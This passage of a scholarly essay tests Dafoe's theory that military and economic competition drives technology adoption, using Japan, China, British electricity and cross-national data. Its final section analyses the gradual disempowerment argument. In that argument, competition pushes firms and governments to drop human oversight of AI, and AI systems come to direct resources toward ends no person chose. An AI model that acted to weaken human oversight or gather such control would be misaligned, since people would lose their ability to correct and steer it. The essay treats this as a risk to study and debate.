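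Competition may not even favour the side that wins battles. *Survival of the weakest* (2022) presents a model in which extractive societies, whose rulers take much of what their subjects produce, have the advantage in a direct fight, but conflict can still end in a balance of power between less extractive societies. The article attributes the difference between Europe and China to the cannon, which allowed the weaker kind of society to survive in Europe, and to the arrival of Genghis Khan, which led to the survival of the stronger kind in China. This explanation is a conjecture about a very large subject and may itself be a just-so story. But the model does show that knowing which side would win a single war isn't enough to predict the long-run result of many wars.

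Dafoe has some safeguards against such stories. He states the conditions under which his theory applies, so a historian who wants to explain a practice by its fitness must first show that people were competing hard over something the practice affected. He also doesn't infer a trend merely from the existence of competition. For a case study, he looked for a society that had deliberately resisted the pressure of military competition, and found one in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. Such a case is useful because people usually come to prefer what they are under pressure to do, which makes it impossible to separate the effects of preference and pressure. When the two conflict, the outcome shows which was stronger.

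These safeguards help, but a historian still needs an independent measure of fitness. For a gun, this could be its range and rate of fire, and for a tax system, the revenue it raises per head. The fitness of a whole way of life is much harder to measure because nobody agrees on what to measure. Adaptationism is therefore more convincing about artillery than about religion or family structure.

### Competitors who change the rules

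Competition doesn't determine the outcome if competitors can change the rules. A firm that is losing under the existing rules can ask for a tariff, a licence requirement or a ban on the rival product instead of adapting, as the lobbies in Milner and Solstad's study do. States can also agree to limit a contest between them. In 1922 five naval powers signed a treaty in Washington that restricted their fleets of battleships, although all of them could see the advantage of having more.

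Dafoe's ranking already allows for this in markets, where society makes the rules and can remake them. For war, he can reply that agreements are hard to keep when no authority enforces them. The Washington limits lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would leave. But they had lasted fourteen years, a long time in naval construction, and a historian of the 1920s would be right to say that the powers had chosen restraint. Whether such restraint lasts depends on whether a power that breaks the agreement gains an advantage before the others can respond.

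A more serious problem is that the ability to change the rules may be a winning trait. A company that is good at lobbying can outlast one that makes better boilers. Under the theory, this can count as selection because the lobbying company survived, but anyone who had predicted the outcome from the quality of the boilers would have been wrong. The phrase "does better in the contest" therefore doesn't mean much unless one can specify the contest in advance.

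### Whether the technology or the competition does the work

Bimber would probably have asked why this theory counts as technological determinism when competition supplies all the pressure. Competition also spreads things that have little to do with technology. After 1793 revolutionary France raised huge armies by conscription, and Prussia, which Napoleon defeated in 1806, introduced general conscription in 1814. The two sides had much the same muskets, and the pressure was as strong as any that Dafoe describes, but it spread a way of recruiting soldiers.

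The test from the start of the report, which keeps the condition fixed and changes only the technology, gives a different answer in other cases. Peoples have fought each other for thousands of years, so war alone can't explain why navies all over the world changed from sail to steam within one century. The steam engine can explain that change, given that wars were already being fought. Adaptationism is a form of technological determinism when a change in the available technology changes which configuration wins. When the technology stays the same and a new law or method of recruitment spreads, "competitive determinism" would be a better name.

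Technology can also affect how intense competition is, which makes the two harder to separate. Distance protected many societies until ships could cross it cheaply and carry heavy guns. The steamship suddenly gave a society that had relied on an ocean for safety a dangerous rival, as well as a reason to change its weapons.

### Whether military competition has weakened

In 2015 Dafoe judged that military competition had become weaker than it was for most of history, which would leave more room for choice. In the 2025 interview, Rob Wiblin asked him whether anyone could believe that Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, plans its cities out of fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition "has declined a lot", and added that there is now much more of a global culture than there was a century ago. But he thought the pressure remained, because the claim that a country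 is losing ground to an adversary can still influence its politics.

The decline has since become harder to see in the data. According to *UCDP*, a June 2026 press release from Uppsala University, the number of armed conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's series begins in 1946. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts 65 active conflicts of all kinds in 35 countries in 2025, also a record. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's (PRIO) list of conflicts between states includes Russia's war against Ukraine, fighting between India and Pakistan and between Thailand and Cambodia, and several confrontations involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States.

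A count of conflicts is a rough measure of what matters to Dafoe's theory. Uppsala includes a conflict once it has killed 25 people in battle in a year, so a border clash counts as much as an invasion. Death tolls are no better, because they can include violence that need not involve any contest between states. Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, reports that around 76,500 people died in 2025 in one-sided violence, in which governments or armed groups attack civilians. A better measure would be something like d, the chance that a state which falls behind will lose its freedom to choose. Most of the eight conflicts do not threaten the existence of either side, though Russia's war does threaten Ukraine's.

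Dafoe's judgement still holds in comparison with the period before 1945, when great powers regularly annexed weaker countries. But the trend may not continue, since fighting between states has increased sharply in the last two years of data. Governments respond to the wars they expect as well as those they fight, and they may now expect more. If so, vicarious selection could grow stronger even if the actual risk of conquest stays low.

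## Tests of the competition theory in Japan, China and Britain

Dafoe's theory is easiest to test where competition grew or weakened while the people and the available technology stayed roughly the same. Japan went through both changes. Civil war divided the country in the sixteenth century, a single government kept the peace from the early seventeenth, and foreign warships ended Japan's isolation in the 1850s. China faced much the same foreign powers but reformed far more slowly. In Britain, a smaller case, war changed how the country organised its electricity supply.

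### Firearms in Japan before 1853

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543. The local lord bought two, and his smiths learned to copy them. Rival lords were fighting over most of Japan at the time, and the gun spread quickly. When Oda Nobunaga defeated the Takeda clan at Nagashino in 1575, his army had at least a thousand gunners, or three thousand according to some chronicles.

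Nobunaga and his successors, Toyotomi Hideyoshi and Tokugawa Ieyasu, unified Japan by force. In 1588 Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over their swords, spears and guns. Ieyasu won the decisive battle at Sekigahara in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. His family's government, the shogunate, lasted until 1868. It required gunsmiths in Kunitomo, a main centre of gun production, to get official permission before filling an order.

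The shogunate also stopped the lords from competing with one another by force. About 260 of them still had their own domains, armies and taxes, and the shogun directly ruled only 15% of the country. According to Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2016), in *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence*, he controlled the rest by keeping each lord's wife and heir in Edo (now Tokyo) as hostages, sending spies and inspectors into the domains, and banning unnecessary contact between neighbouring domains. The shogunate also forbade Japanese ships to travel abroad and admitted only Chinese and Dutch ships, at Nagasaki. After it put down a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had no large war for more than two centuries.

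In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese deliberately went back from firearms to swords, and he took this as proof that a society can give up an advanced weapon. He thought the large samurai class disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman, and that swords had a symbolic and aesthetic value that guns lacked. But he also said that Japan could do without guns because the islands were hard to invade.

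Historians of Japan have since shown that the Japanese did not give up the gun. David Howell's article "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan" (2009) describes many guns in the countryside. Villagers used them to hunt and to drive boar and deer off their crops, and officials registered these guns and treated them as farm tools. Protesting peasants generally left them at home. The lords' armies also kept companies of gunners, and teachers of gunnery continued to take pupils.

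Perrin's account holds up only in its claim that Japanese guns hardly improved. In 1850 most of them were still matchlocks, which a soldier fires by touching a burning cord to the powder. European armies had replaced the matchlock with the flintlock by the early eighteenth century, and by 1850 they were replacing the flintlock too. The Dutch traders at Nagasaki could have supplied newer models if the shogunate had wanted them in quantity.

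The Japanese case fits Dafoe's theory but is a weak test of it, because almost any theory would predict that people at peace spend little on better weapons. It would be a stronger test if the Japanese had refused better guns while a dangerous enemy had them, but for most of the period no such enemy was near. The case also doesn't show that rivals can agree to give up a weapon, since the contest ended when one of them had beaten all the others and could punish any lord who rearmed.

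The shogunate's interest in guns revived as foreign threats grew. From the 1790s officials worried about Russian expansion in Sakhalin and the Kurile Islands, north of Japan. Britain's defeat of China in the First Opium War (1839–42) worried them more. In 1841 Takashima Shūhan, a Nagasaki official who had studied Western gunnery with the Dutch, drilled troops with modern weapons in front of the shogun's officials. His enemies at court had him arrested the next year, and he was still in custody when the Americans arrived.

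### Perry's arrival and the Meiji reforms

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States sailed four warships into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. The authorities released Takashima the same year. The shogunate gave way to Perry's demand in a treaty of 1854. Under further treaties in 1858, it opened more ports, gave up the right to set its own tariffs, and exempted foreigners from Japanese law.

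Coastal domains first responded by casting cannon and buying firearms, and many got into financial trouble. Each was too small to defend itself, and the others did not help. In 1863 British ships shelled Kagoshima, the capital of the Satsuma domain, after Satsuma men killed an English merchant. Western ships also attacked the Choshu domain's batteries at Shimonoseki. Koyama and colleagues note that the shogunate and the other domains watched both attacks without taking part.

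Satsuma and Choshu led the coalition that overthrew the shogunate in 1868 and restored the emperor as head of state, under the reign name Meiji. The new government abolished the domains in 1871. Over the next two years it opened a railway and introduced compulsory schooling, conscription and a national land tax. It had replaced the old political order within about twenty years of Perry's arrival.

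These reforms are better evidence for Dafoe's theory than the guns, because the reformers went against both their slogans and the interests of their own class. The coalition had fought under the motto "revere the emperor and expel the barbarians", and it dropped the second half once it had power. Its leaders were mostly samurai, yet in 1876 their government ended the samurai's hereditary stipends and their right to carry swords. The next year it put down a rebellion of 80,000 samurai in Satsuma, the home of many of its own members. Peasants also resisted, and in some prefectures they rioted over a rumour that the government was draining people's blood and sending it down the new telegraph wires to foreigners.

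Which side won the civil war probably made little difference to the broad outcome, a centralised state with Western weapons and schools. Before it fell, the shogunate had started to build a modern navy and planned the railway from Edo to Yokohama. It also wanted a central government, headed by the shogun's family. Koyama and colleagues find no major disagreement between the two sides over the need to replace the old system of domains.

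Some of Japan's borrowing served diplomatic rather than military ends. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, report that Japan adopted Western police and courts partly to persuade the powers to revise the treaties of 1858, and that it gave its constitution a democratic appearance to impress them. In 1887 the statesman Inoue Kaoru spoke of building "a new, European-style empire on the edge of Asia". European-style courts gave Japan no advantage in battle, but foreign governments required them before they would give up their legal privileges and treat Japan as an equal. In this case Japan was following social rules set by other states.

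Perry's arrival made Japan more afraid of the West. It also brought trade, foreign instructors and the chance to study abroad, which made Japan better able to copy the West. We can't fully separate the effects of these two changes. But the Dutch had been at Nagasaki for two centuries with much of the same knowledge, and few officials had shown much interest in using it until they felt threatened.

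### Why China took longer

Qing China faced Western military power before Japan did. Britain defeated it in 1842, and Britain and France defeated it again in 1860. Russia took about 600,000 square kilometres of its territory in 1858 and more in 1860. China was also richer than Japan and had a central bureaucracy that recruited by examination, while Japan was a collection of domains. If outside pressure were all that mattered, we would expect China to have reformed first.

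The Qing bought and built modern weapons. From 1861, officials in the Self-Strengthening Movement set up arsenals and shipyards, as well as schools to translate Western science. According to research by Benjamin Elman that Koyama and colleagues cite, foreign observers thought China's Jiangnan Arsenal and Fuzhou Shipyard were more advanced than Japan's main dockyard until the 1880s. Some observers still considered the Chinese ships better armed when the two countries went to war in 1894, but Japan won decisively.

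China had copied the weapons but not the organisation behind them. According to Haym and Motin, its tax revenue was around 30 million taels of silver a year in 1800 and had barely risen by 1890. Its first working railway, 14.5 kilometres long, was dismantled in 1877 amid local unrest, and the Empress Dowager Cixi did not allow railways to develop until 1889. A more ambitious reform programme in 1898 ended in a conservative coup. The court committed itself to reforms like Japan's only after foreign armies had occupied Beijing in 1900, almost sixty years after China's first defeat.

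Japan won the war of 1894–95, although a comparison of guns alone would have favoured China. The result shows why Dafoe's theory includes organisation as well as weapons.

Haym and Motin attribute the delay to embeddedness, their term for how firmly a state holds on to its old practices. They argue that it depends on the state's past position. China had dominated East Asia for centuries, so its rulers could believe that the old ways would work again. Many officials in the 1860s thought China had lost only because it had held back. China had long overshadowed Japan, whose leaders had no such record to defend. Reform also needs agreement among the officials who must carry it out. When the Qing court raised taxes after the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war from 1850 to 1864, provincial administrators offset the increase with informal reductions.

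This account risks being circular, because Haym and Motin say that embeddedness shows itself in resistance to reform, which is what they want to explain. They avoid this problem when they measure embeddedness by how long a state had been dominant, since a historian can check that separately. But with only two countries, the effect of past dominance can't be separated from the effects of size, wealth, a foreign ruling dynasty and much else. They suggest the Ottoman Empire and the Soviet Union as further cases. Both were former great powers that reformed late, which fits the account, but a proper test would also need dominant states that adapted quickly.

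Koyama and colleagues think that geography can explain the difference without any appeal to beliefs. In their model, a country is a line of length χ, and enemies may attack at either end. A government chooses its military and administrative strength M, which weakens with distance from its base. What it has left after defending itself is

V = χy − m₀ − θM²,

where y is the tax from each unit of territory, m₀ is the fixed cost of having a government at all, and θ sets how fast costs rise with strength. A single government in a short country can cover both ends cheaply from the middle. In a long country, it needs so much strength to reach both ends that two governments, each defending one end, may do better.

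Their numerical example gives "Japan" a length of 2 and "China" a length of 18. If an attack of strength 5 threatens both ends of Japan, one government has a surplus of about 3.3, while two separate governments have a combined deficit of about 2.3, so Japan should unite. If China faces only a threat of 20 from the northern steppe, one government has a surplus of about 136. If it also faces a threat of 5 from the sea, one government has a deficit of about 465, while two have a combined surplus of about 125.

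The model fits some of what happened in China. In 1874 two senior statesmen, Zuo Zongtang and Li Hongzhang, argued openly over whether to defend the land frontier or the coast first. The court had already let provincial leaders raise their own armies during the Taiping Rebellion, and it later left much of the coastal defence to one of those leaders, Li. The provincial assemblies it created as part of the reforms helped bring down the dynasty in 1911–12 by declaring independence.

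The example depends heavily on the numbers, though. With the same values, and threats of 5 at both ends, a country only a little over a third longer than "Japan" would do better with two governments. Nobody has measured how fast a real government's strength declines with distance, so the model shows only that size could have produced the difference. The model also needs a lower limit on size. Korea and Vietnam were compact and had long histories as states, but both lost their independence, and Koyama and colleagues suggest that they were too small to pay for an adequate defence.

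The two explanations conflict on one point, the effect of geography. Haym and Motin say that geography should have made China reform before Japan, because China had long land borders with expanding empires while the sea protected Japan. This is a good objection to the simple view that more danger brings more reform, but it doesn't answer Koyama and colleagues, who claim that danger on two distant fronts pulls a large state in different directions.

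Neither explanation of the delay refutes Dafoe. Haym and Motin agree that competition pushed both Japan and China towards reform, and use beliefs and divisions among officials to explain why China took decades longer. China eventually moved in the same direction as Japan, after defeats that fit the theory quite well. The case would have been much stronger evidence against the theory if China had kept its old army and taxes and still withstood its rivals.

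The geopolitical explanation is a bigger problem for a stronger version of the theory, in which competition drives every state towards the same form of government. If Koyama and colleagues are right, the same foreign threat gave Japan reason to centralise and China reason to decentralise. Competition can then favour modern artillery everywhere while favouring opposite political arrangements in countries of different sizes. A determinist could predict that both countries would want the artillery, but could not predict either one's form of government without knowing its size and frontiers.

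### Electricity in Britain

Thomas Hughes's *Networks of Power* describes how Britain came to have many small, separate electricity systems. Shortly before the First World War, London had about 65 utilities with 70 generating stations, which supplied current at ten different frequencies. Larger systems were technically possible, and Chicago and Berlin already had them. But British local authorities wanted to keep control of their own supply, and Parliament usually sided with them. In 1905 the engineer Charles Merz backed a bill to supply London from a few large stations, but it failed.

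Linking power systems helps partly because towns can share spare capacity. A town that generates its own power needs an extra generator in case one breaks down, and the extra one stands idle most of the time. Two linked towns can share a single spare, because their generators will rarely fail on the same day. They can also burn less coal by running the most efficient station for longer hours. Local politicians could ignore these savings in peacetime, because expensive electricity did not threaten a town's survival.

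The war made the waste harder to tolerate, because munitions factories needed far more power while coal, labour and new equipment were scarce. The government pressed neighbouring utilities to connect their systems, and some that had refused for years did so. The technology had changed little since 1914 and the engineers were mostly the same people, but keeping the systems separate now did the country more harm.

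War was not necessary for the change, since Merz had already built a large regional system around Newcastle before the war, in an area with heavy industry and cooperative local authorities. Demand also rose sharply during the war, so the war may have caused the change mainly by increasing demand, and only partly by making politicians willing to override local interests. A big enough rise in demand in peacetime might have had a similar effect.

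Later events help to separate these possibilities. A government committee recommended large district systems in 1918, but before the Electricity (Supply) Act passed in 1919, the House of Lords removed the compulsory powers needed to create them. Electricity would be in demand for a long time, but the emergency was over, and the local interests recovered some of their strength. This is roughly what Dafoe's theory predicts when competition weakens. In 1926, when Britain was at peace but worried that its industry was falling behind other countries, Parliament set up a central board to build a national grid. By then the wartime links had given engineers several years' experience of running joined systems, so part of the war's effect continued after it ended.

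### Twenty technologies over two centuries

Researchers may have picked case studies like these because they fit the theory. Milner and Solstad avoid this problem by looking at as many countries as they can from 1820 to 2008. For each technology, they record how much a country had per person, such as kilometres of railway, and how fast that amount grew each year. They stop counting a technology once it becomes outdated, so that a country doesn't appear backward for sending fewer telegrams after it got telephones.

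They calculate the concentration of power, which they take to be low when competition is strong, from each state's average share of six world totals: population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel, and energy use. If πᵢ is the share of state i and there are n states, concentration is

C = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)].

This measure is 0 if all states are equally strong and 1 if one state has all the power. Over the two centuries it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. Milner and Solstad show separately that wars and disputes were more common, and military spending was higher, when the measure was low.

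A one-standard-deviation fall in concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, is associated with a rise in the average growth of technology use from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. That rise would cut the time it takes for use of a new technology to double from a little over 16 years to a little over 12. The difference is larger than those associated with civil war, war between states, or a similar change in how democratic a country is. War itself has no clear relationship with adoption, so the threat of losing may encourage adoption more than the fighting, which is also destructive.

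Televisions and cash machines are unlikely to help a country in a conflict, so fear of rivals should have little effect on their spread. When Milner and Solstad leave these two out, the estimated effect of competition on the other technologies grows by about 20%. This is modest evidence because only two technologies were removed, but it is what one would expect if governments were worried about their security.

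How much competition explains depends heavily on scale. In the data on single countries and technologies, the main model accounts for only about 9% of the variation, even with regime type, war and the distance to other users included. When Milner and Solstad average everything into one figure per year, the concentration of power alone accounts for about 40%. Some increase was inevitable, because averaging cancels out local differences. Still, someone who knew how evenly power was spread could say a fair amount about the pace of adoption worldwide, but very little about a single case such as tractors in Spain.

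The margins of error in the main analysis are probably too narrow, because they account for similarity within each country and technology but not within each year. The yearly averages avoid that mistake, though successive years are still very similar. When Milner and Solstad add the world's average level of democracy to the main analysis, the estimated effect of concentration falls by about a third. They acknowledge that their tests of timing don't prove that changes in concentration cause changes in adoption.

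Adoption may also slow when a few states hold most of the power because they can agree to keep technology from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to some extent with nuclear weapons. In that case, adoption would be slow because buyers could not get the technology, not because they felt safe without it. Milner and Solstad think this matters mostly for the most advanced and most military technologies, since governments seldom restricted other technologies.

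They use Sweden's railways to illustrate the mechanism. By 1853 parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private companies had failed to build any. The Crimean War broke out that October. Parliament met in late November and soon decided in favour of state funding. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Everyone had known for years that railways could move troops, so the decision did not come from new information about the technology. In the early 1870s railway building took almost 15% of all government revenue.

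The Swedish case supports the theory better than it supports the statistical measure. Between 1845 and 1853, concentration fell by only a third of a standard deviation, which on Milner and Solstad's estimate would add less than half a percentage point to yearly growth. The members of parliament were reacting to a war that had just started between great powers rather than to this small change in concentration.

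### Direction, speed and exceptions

The evidence for a common direction is strongest for equipment. Japan, China and Sweden all eventually built railways, and Japan and China acquired modern artillery, although powerful groups in each country had opposed these changes. The record is mixed for political organisation. Governments in Japan, Sweden and Britain gained more central control, but the Qing government lost it, possibly for reasons that would have applied to any state of its size. Dafoe's theory therefore predicts what states will build more reliably than how they will govern themselves.

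The theory is little help in predicting how quickly a country will change. Sweden changed course within months, Japan took about twenty years to replace its political order, and China took almost sixty to commit to a similar change. Much of the delay came from landowners, local councils and provincial officials, the sort of people constructivist historians study. Someone in Beijing in 1880 who doubted that China would ever adopt Western institutions would have seemed right for another twenty years, most of an official's career.

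Some of the exceptions fit the theory's conditions. Tokugawa Japan neglected its guns until it faced a foreign threat, and then had to catch up. Newcastle is a different kind of exception. It linked its power stations without a war, so competition between states is not the only thing that can produce the same result. Korea and Vietnam show that pressure can destroy a state before it adapts, so a historian who looked only at the survivors would overestimate how often pressure leads to reform.

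Most of these cases involve competition getting stronger. We have much less evidence about what happens when it weakens, and the two examples differ. In Japan the shogunate had defeated every rival and could keep the peace for two centuries, while in Britain peace in 1918 only slowed a change that Parliament resumed eight years later.

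## The gradual disempowerment argument, premise by premise

Meiji Japan responded to foreign warships by sending children to school and conscripting young men, because strong industry and a strong army needed many capable people in the 1870s. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that AI could remove this need, and that competition might then push firms and governments to manage without people. A version for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning is titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

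### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims. They call an institution "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. The other two columns below contain assumptions that they don't list but that their claims seem to depend on.

| Claim | Assumption about competition | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this. | None | Whole societies today |
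| 2. People keep them that way explicitly, by voting and buying, and implicitly, because institutions need human labour and thought. | Institutions that neglect the people they need do worse than their rivals | Whole societies over generations |
| 3. If institutions need people less, both kinds of influence weaken. | Institutions that replace people do better than those that don't | Industries and states over years or decades |
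| 4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively. | Whoever collects the rewards grows at the expense of others | Single firms and upwards |
| 5. A loss of influence in one system makes losses in the others more likely. | Winners in one system can spend their gains in another | A whole society |
| 6. People could permanently lose so much influence that they can't even secure their basic needs. | Competition continues, and no large region can stay out of it | All of humanity |

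People steer institutions explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. Implicit alignment works without anyone intending it. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas find it worth their while to supply one. They do so because customers have money, which most of them earn by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and for over a century about 60% of national output has been paid to workers. If AI did the work, the money would by default stop going to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

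Nobody has seen an advanced economy that can do without human labour, so it is hard to say how much implicit alignment matters. Needing people's labour isn't enough to make an institution serve them. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers and treated them brutally. A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that labour gives people influence mainly when they are free to refuse or leave, but then implicit alignment depends on legal rights as well as on the demand for labour.

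Claim 3 also relies on a forecast about technology. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, think AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work, which would leave workers few tasks to move to. In a simplified model they include, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it can do every task. If actual wages followed that path, good pay in the early years would not show that the danger had passed.

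Claim 4 concerns harm that is already profitable. A company that profits from an addictive product needs designers, lawyers and scientists, and some of them refuse the work or talk to journalists. AI systems doing the same jobs might do neither. Developers could train AI systems to refuse as well, but then a less scrupulous developer could win such companies as customers.

### Four incentives to adopt AI

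The main incentive is competitive pressure. If AI systems make better and faster decisions about investment and suppliers, firms that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind firms that don't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes much the same argument, predicting that AI will replace human managers because keeping them "courts immediate economic disadvantage", not because anyone wants to surrender authority. The argument applies to an industry over several years. A single firm with loyal customers or a local monopoly could keep its managers much longer.

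Kulveit and colleagues call the next incentive scalability. Training a human expert takes years, but a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Investors will therefore prefer companies that can grow this way. This incentive doesn't strictly need competition, since a monopolist would also like cheap copies, but a monopolist can safely ignore it.

There are also governance gaps, since employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but face few equivalents for AI. Suppose a clerk costs £40,000 a year, including £5,000 in payroll tax, and an AI system costs £37,000 for the same work. The employer saves £3,000 by switching, although without the tax the clerk would be cheaper. Because the saving depends on tax law, a parliament could reverse the result by taxing both equally. This incentive to switch would be near the least deterministic end of Dafoe's ranking.

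The last incentive is anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and firms stop paying for training in skills that they expect AI to take over. Fewer people then have the skills, which makes AI more necessary. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. If medical students had believed him, the resulting shortage might have looked like evidence that he was right. But according to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has since hired 55% more radiologists while adopting over 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. This is only one hospital, but it shows that AI can spread through a profession without shrinking it, at least while people still do part of the work.

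### One firm that keeps strict oversight

In a hypothetical freight company, managers approve every route and purchase. A typical contract takes 90 hours of work and 10 hours of approval. If AI does the work ten times faster, the contract takes 19 hours, more than half of them spent on approval. A rival that skips approval finishes in 9 hours. If AI does the work 100 times faster, the company needs 10.9 hours and the rival 0.9. Each improvement in AI makes the delay from approval larger relative to the rival's total time, even though the managers are no slower than before.

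*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes this process inside the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Once AI agents do most of the research work, each step that people still perform becomes a bottleneck, and holding back is a greater disadvantage the more rivals automate. The argument fits these companies unusually well, because they expect an early lead to last and much of their work is software, so they wait on physical processes less than, for example, a freight company does.

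In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept part of this argument. They write that if a person must approve every action an AI system takes, either the person ends up approving actions without really checking them or the firm loses to a less safe competitor. But they deny that firms must give up control. They argue that a firm can audit an AI system before using it, monitor it and intervene when something looks wrong, restrict what it can access, and have it stop automatically at set limits.

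Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to reward such control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to make business sense. They point to self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, also leads in safety outcomes. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, partly because it lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

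Whether oversight is a cost or an advantage depends on how often AI fails and who pays when it does. Suppose that one freight contract in 1,000 goes badly wrong and costs the company £50,000, an average of £50 per contract. If managers approve every contract and catch 80% of these errors, they save £40 per contract, but their approval costs £100, so the company loses money. Checking only the riskiest twentieth of contracts costs an average of £5 per contract and, if half of the serious errors occur there, saves £20. The most profitable company therefore keeps some oversight, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. If a new liability law raised the cost of an error to £500,000, even full approval would pay for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies in mining, meatpacking and other industries once competed by neglecting safety, and argue that such races end when regulation makes companies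 bear the cost.

Suppose that AI becomes ten times more reliable and the liability law doesn't pass. The selective check then saves only £2 per contract but still costs £5, so a sensible company drops it. The company kept oversight to catch errors, and there are now too few errors to justify the expense.

Market forces also discourage only harm that somebody notices and can trace. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say these forces were probably not enough in the case of social media, partly because it is hard to attribute social harm to a particular product. A gradual loss of influence would probably resemble the harms of social media more than a car crash. The freight company's managers and drivers would still have lost their say even if the AI chose every route perfectly.

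The bigger disagreement is about claim 3. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying tasks and controlling AI, so institutions would still need people. They exclude military AI from their analysis, although competition may be strongest there. They also expect the economic effects to take decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This is fair, because the gradual disempowerment argument doesn't require sudden effects. But slow adoption would give governments more time to respond.

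People may also struggle to stay good at control. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI wears down the mental skills that reliable oversight requires. They think better design could counteract this, but that current AI agents make it worse. A firm could then have enough human overseers but little effective oversight.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds an intermediate stage to the argument. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems working alone. If these teams work more efficiently, they could win even if their output reflects human values less well. People would then lose influence while still employed, so employment figures would not show the loss.

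### Growing richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole looks rich.

To illustrate the relative kind, suppose that people direct 99% of an economy and AI systems direct 1% towards ends that no person chose. The human part grows by 2% a year and the AI part by 15%, so the two are equal after about 38 years. By then people have more than twice the resources they started with, but their share has fallen to half, which anyone who looked only at living standards would miss.

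Absolute disempowerment becomes possible when buyers in both parts of the economy bid for the same scarce resources, such as land, energy and raw materials. If a household's income doubles but the prices of food and heating quadruple, the household can buy only half as much of each. Companies might also stop maintaining supply chains for human necessities if other customers paid more. Some goods could stay cheap, including entertainment and conversation with AI companions. The argument concerns competition between buyers in large markets, so one town's generosity to its residents would not refute it.

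Delegating decisions to AI is not enough to produce either outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. Someone who hasn't chosen a share for twenty years can still dismiss their pension manager. Disempowerment would begin when they could no longer realistically dismiss the manager, or when doing so no longer made any difference.

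### Whether owners keep control without working

The researcher Tom Davidson thinks the AI-directed 1% in the example would normally belong to people. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that human wages may disappear, but points out that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, they might multiply until competition drove those wages down to subsistence, or governments could tax them heavily. He also sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own capital. Competition can explain why owners stop making decisions, but an owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits.

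*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, suggests one reason they might. If a company run by an AI does well, its human owner might rationally offer the AI a salary, meaning permission to use some of the company's assets for the AI's own goals. This would happen only if AI systems had goals of their own and worked better when paid, which is speculative.

Owners could also lose power without giving anything away. Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), compares them to the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to the entrepreneurs who built the new industries. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objects that aristocrats were not a single class with shared interests. Some of them made fortunes from coal and canals. The entrepreneurs who overtook the rest were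 also human, so the comparison shows that ownership can move between groups of people, but not that humans can lose it altogether.

Most people may own very little in any case. *Capital in the 22nd Century* summarises the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that large fortunes tend to earn higher returns than small ones, because their owners can pay for better managers and have access to more investments. For example, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. If capital became the only source of income, this advantage would matter more than it does today.

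Legal ownership may also stop giving owners any control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends the money. Shareholders of an AI-run company could end up in a similar position if they couldn't understand what it did. The monarchy is a weaker example of power lost without notice or resistance. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688.

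Davidson thinks power is more likely to become concentrated among a few owners, executives and officials. He guesses that all humans losing power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of aligning AI, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He calls his notes very rough, so the number shouldn't carry much weight, but his reason is more useful. Only a few dozen people lead the most important states and AI companies. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement.

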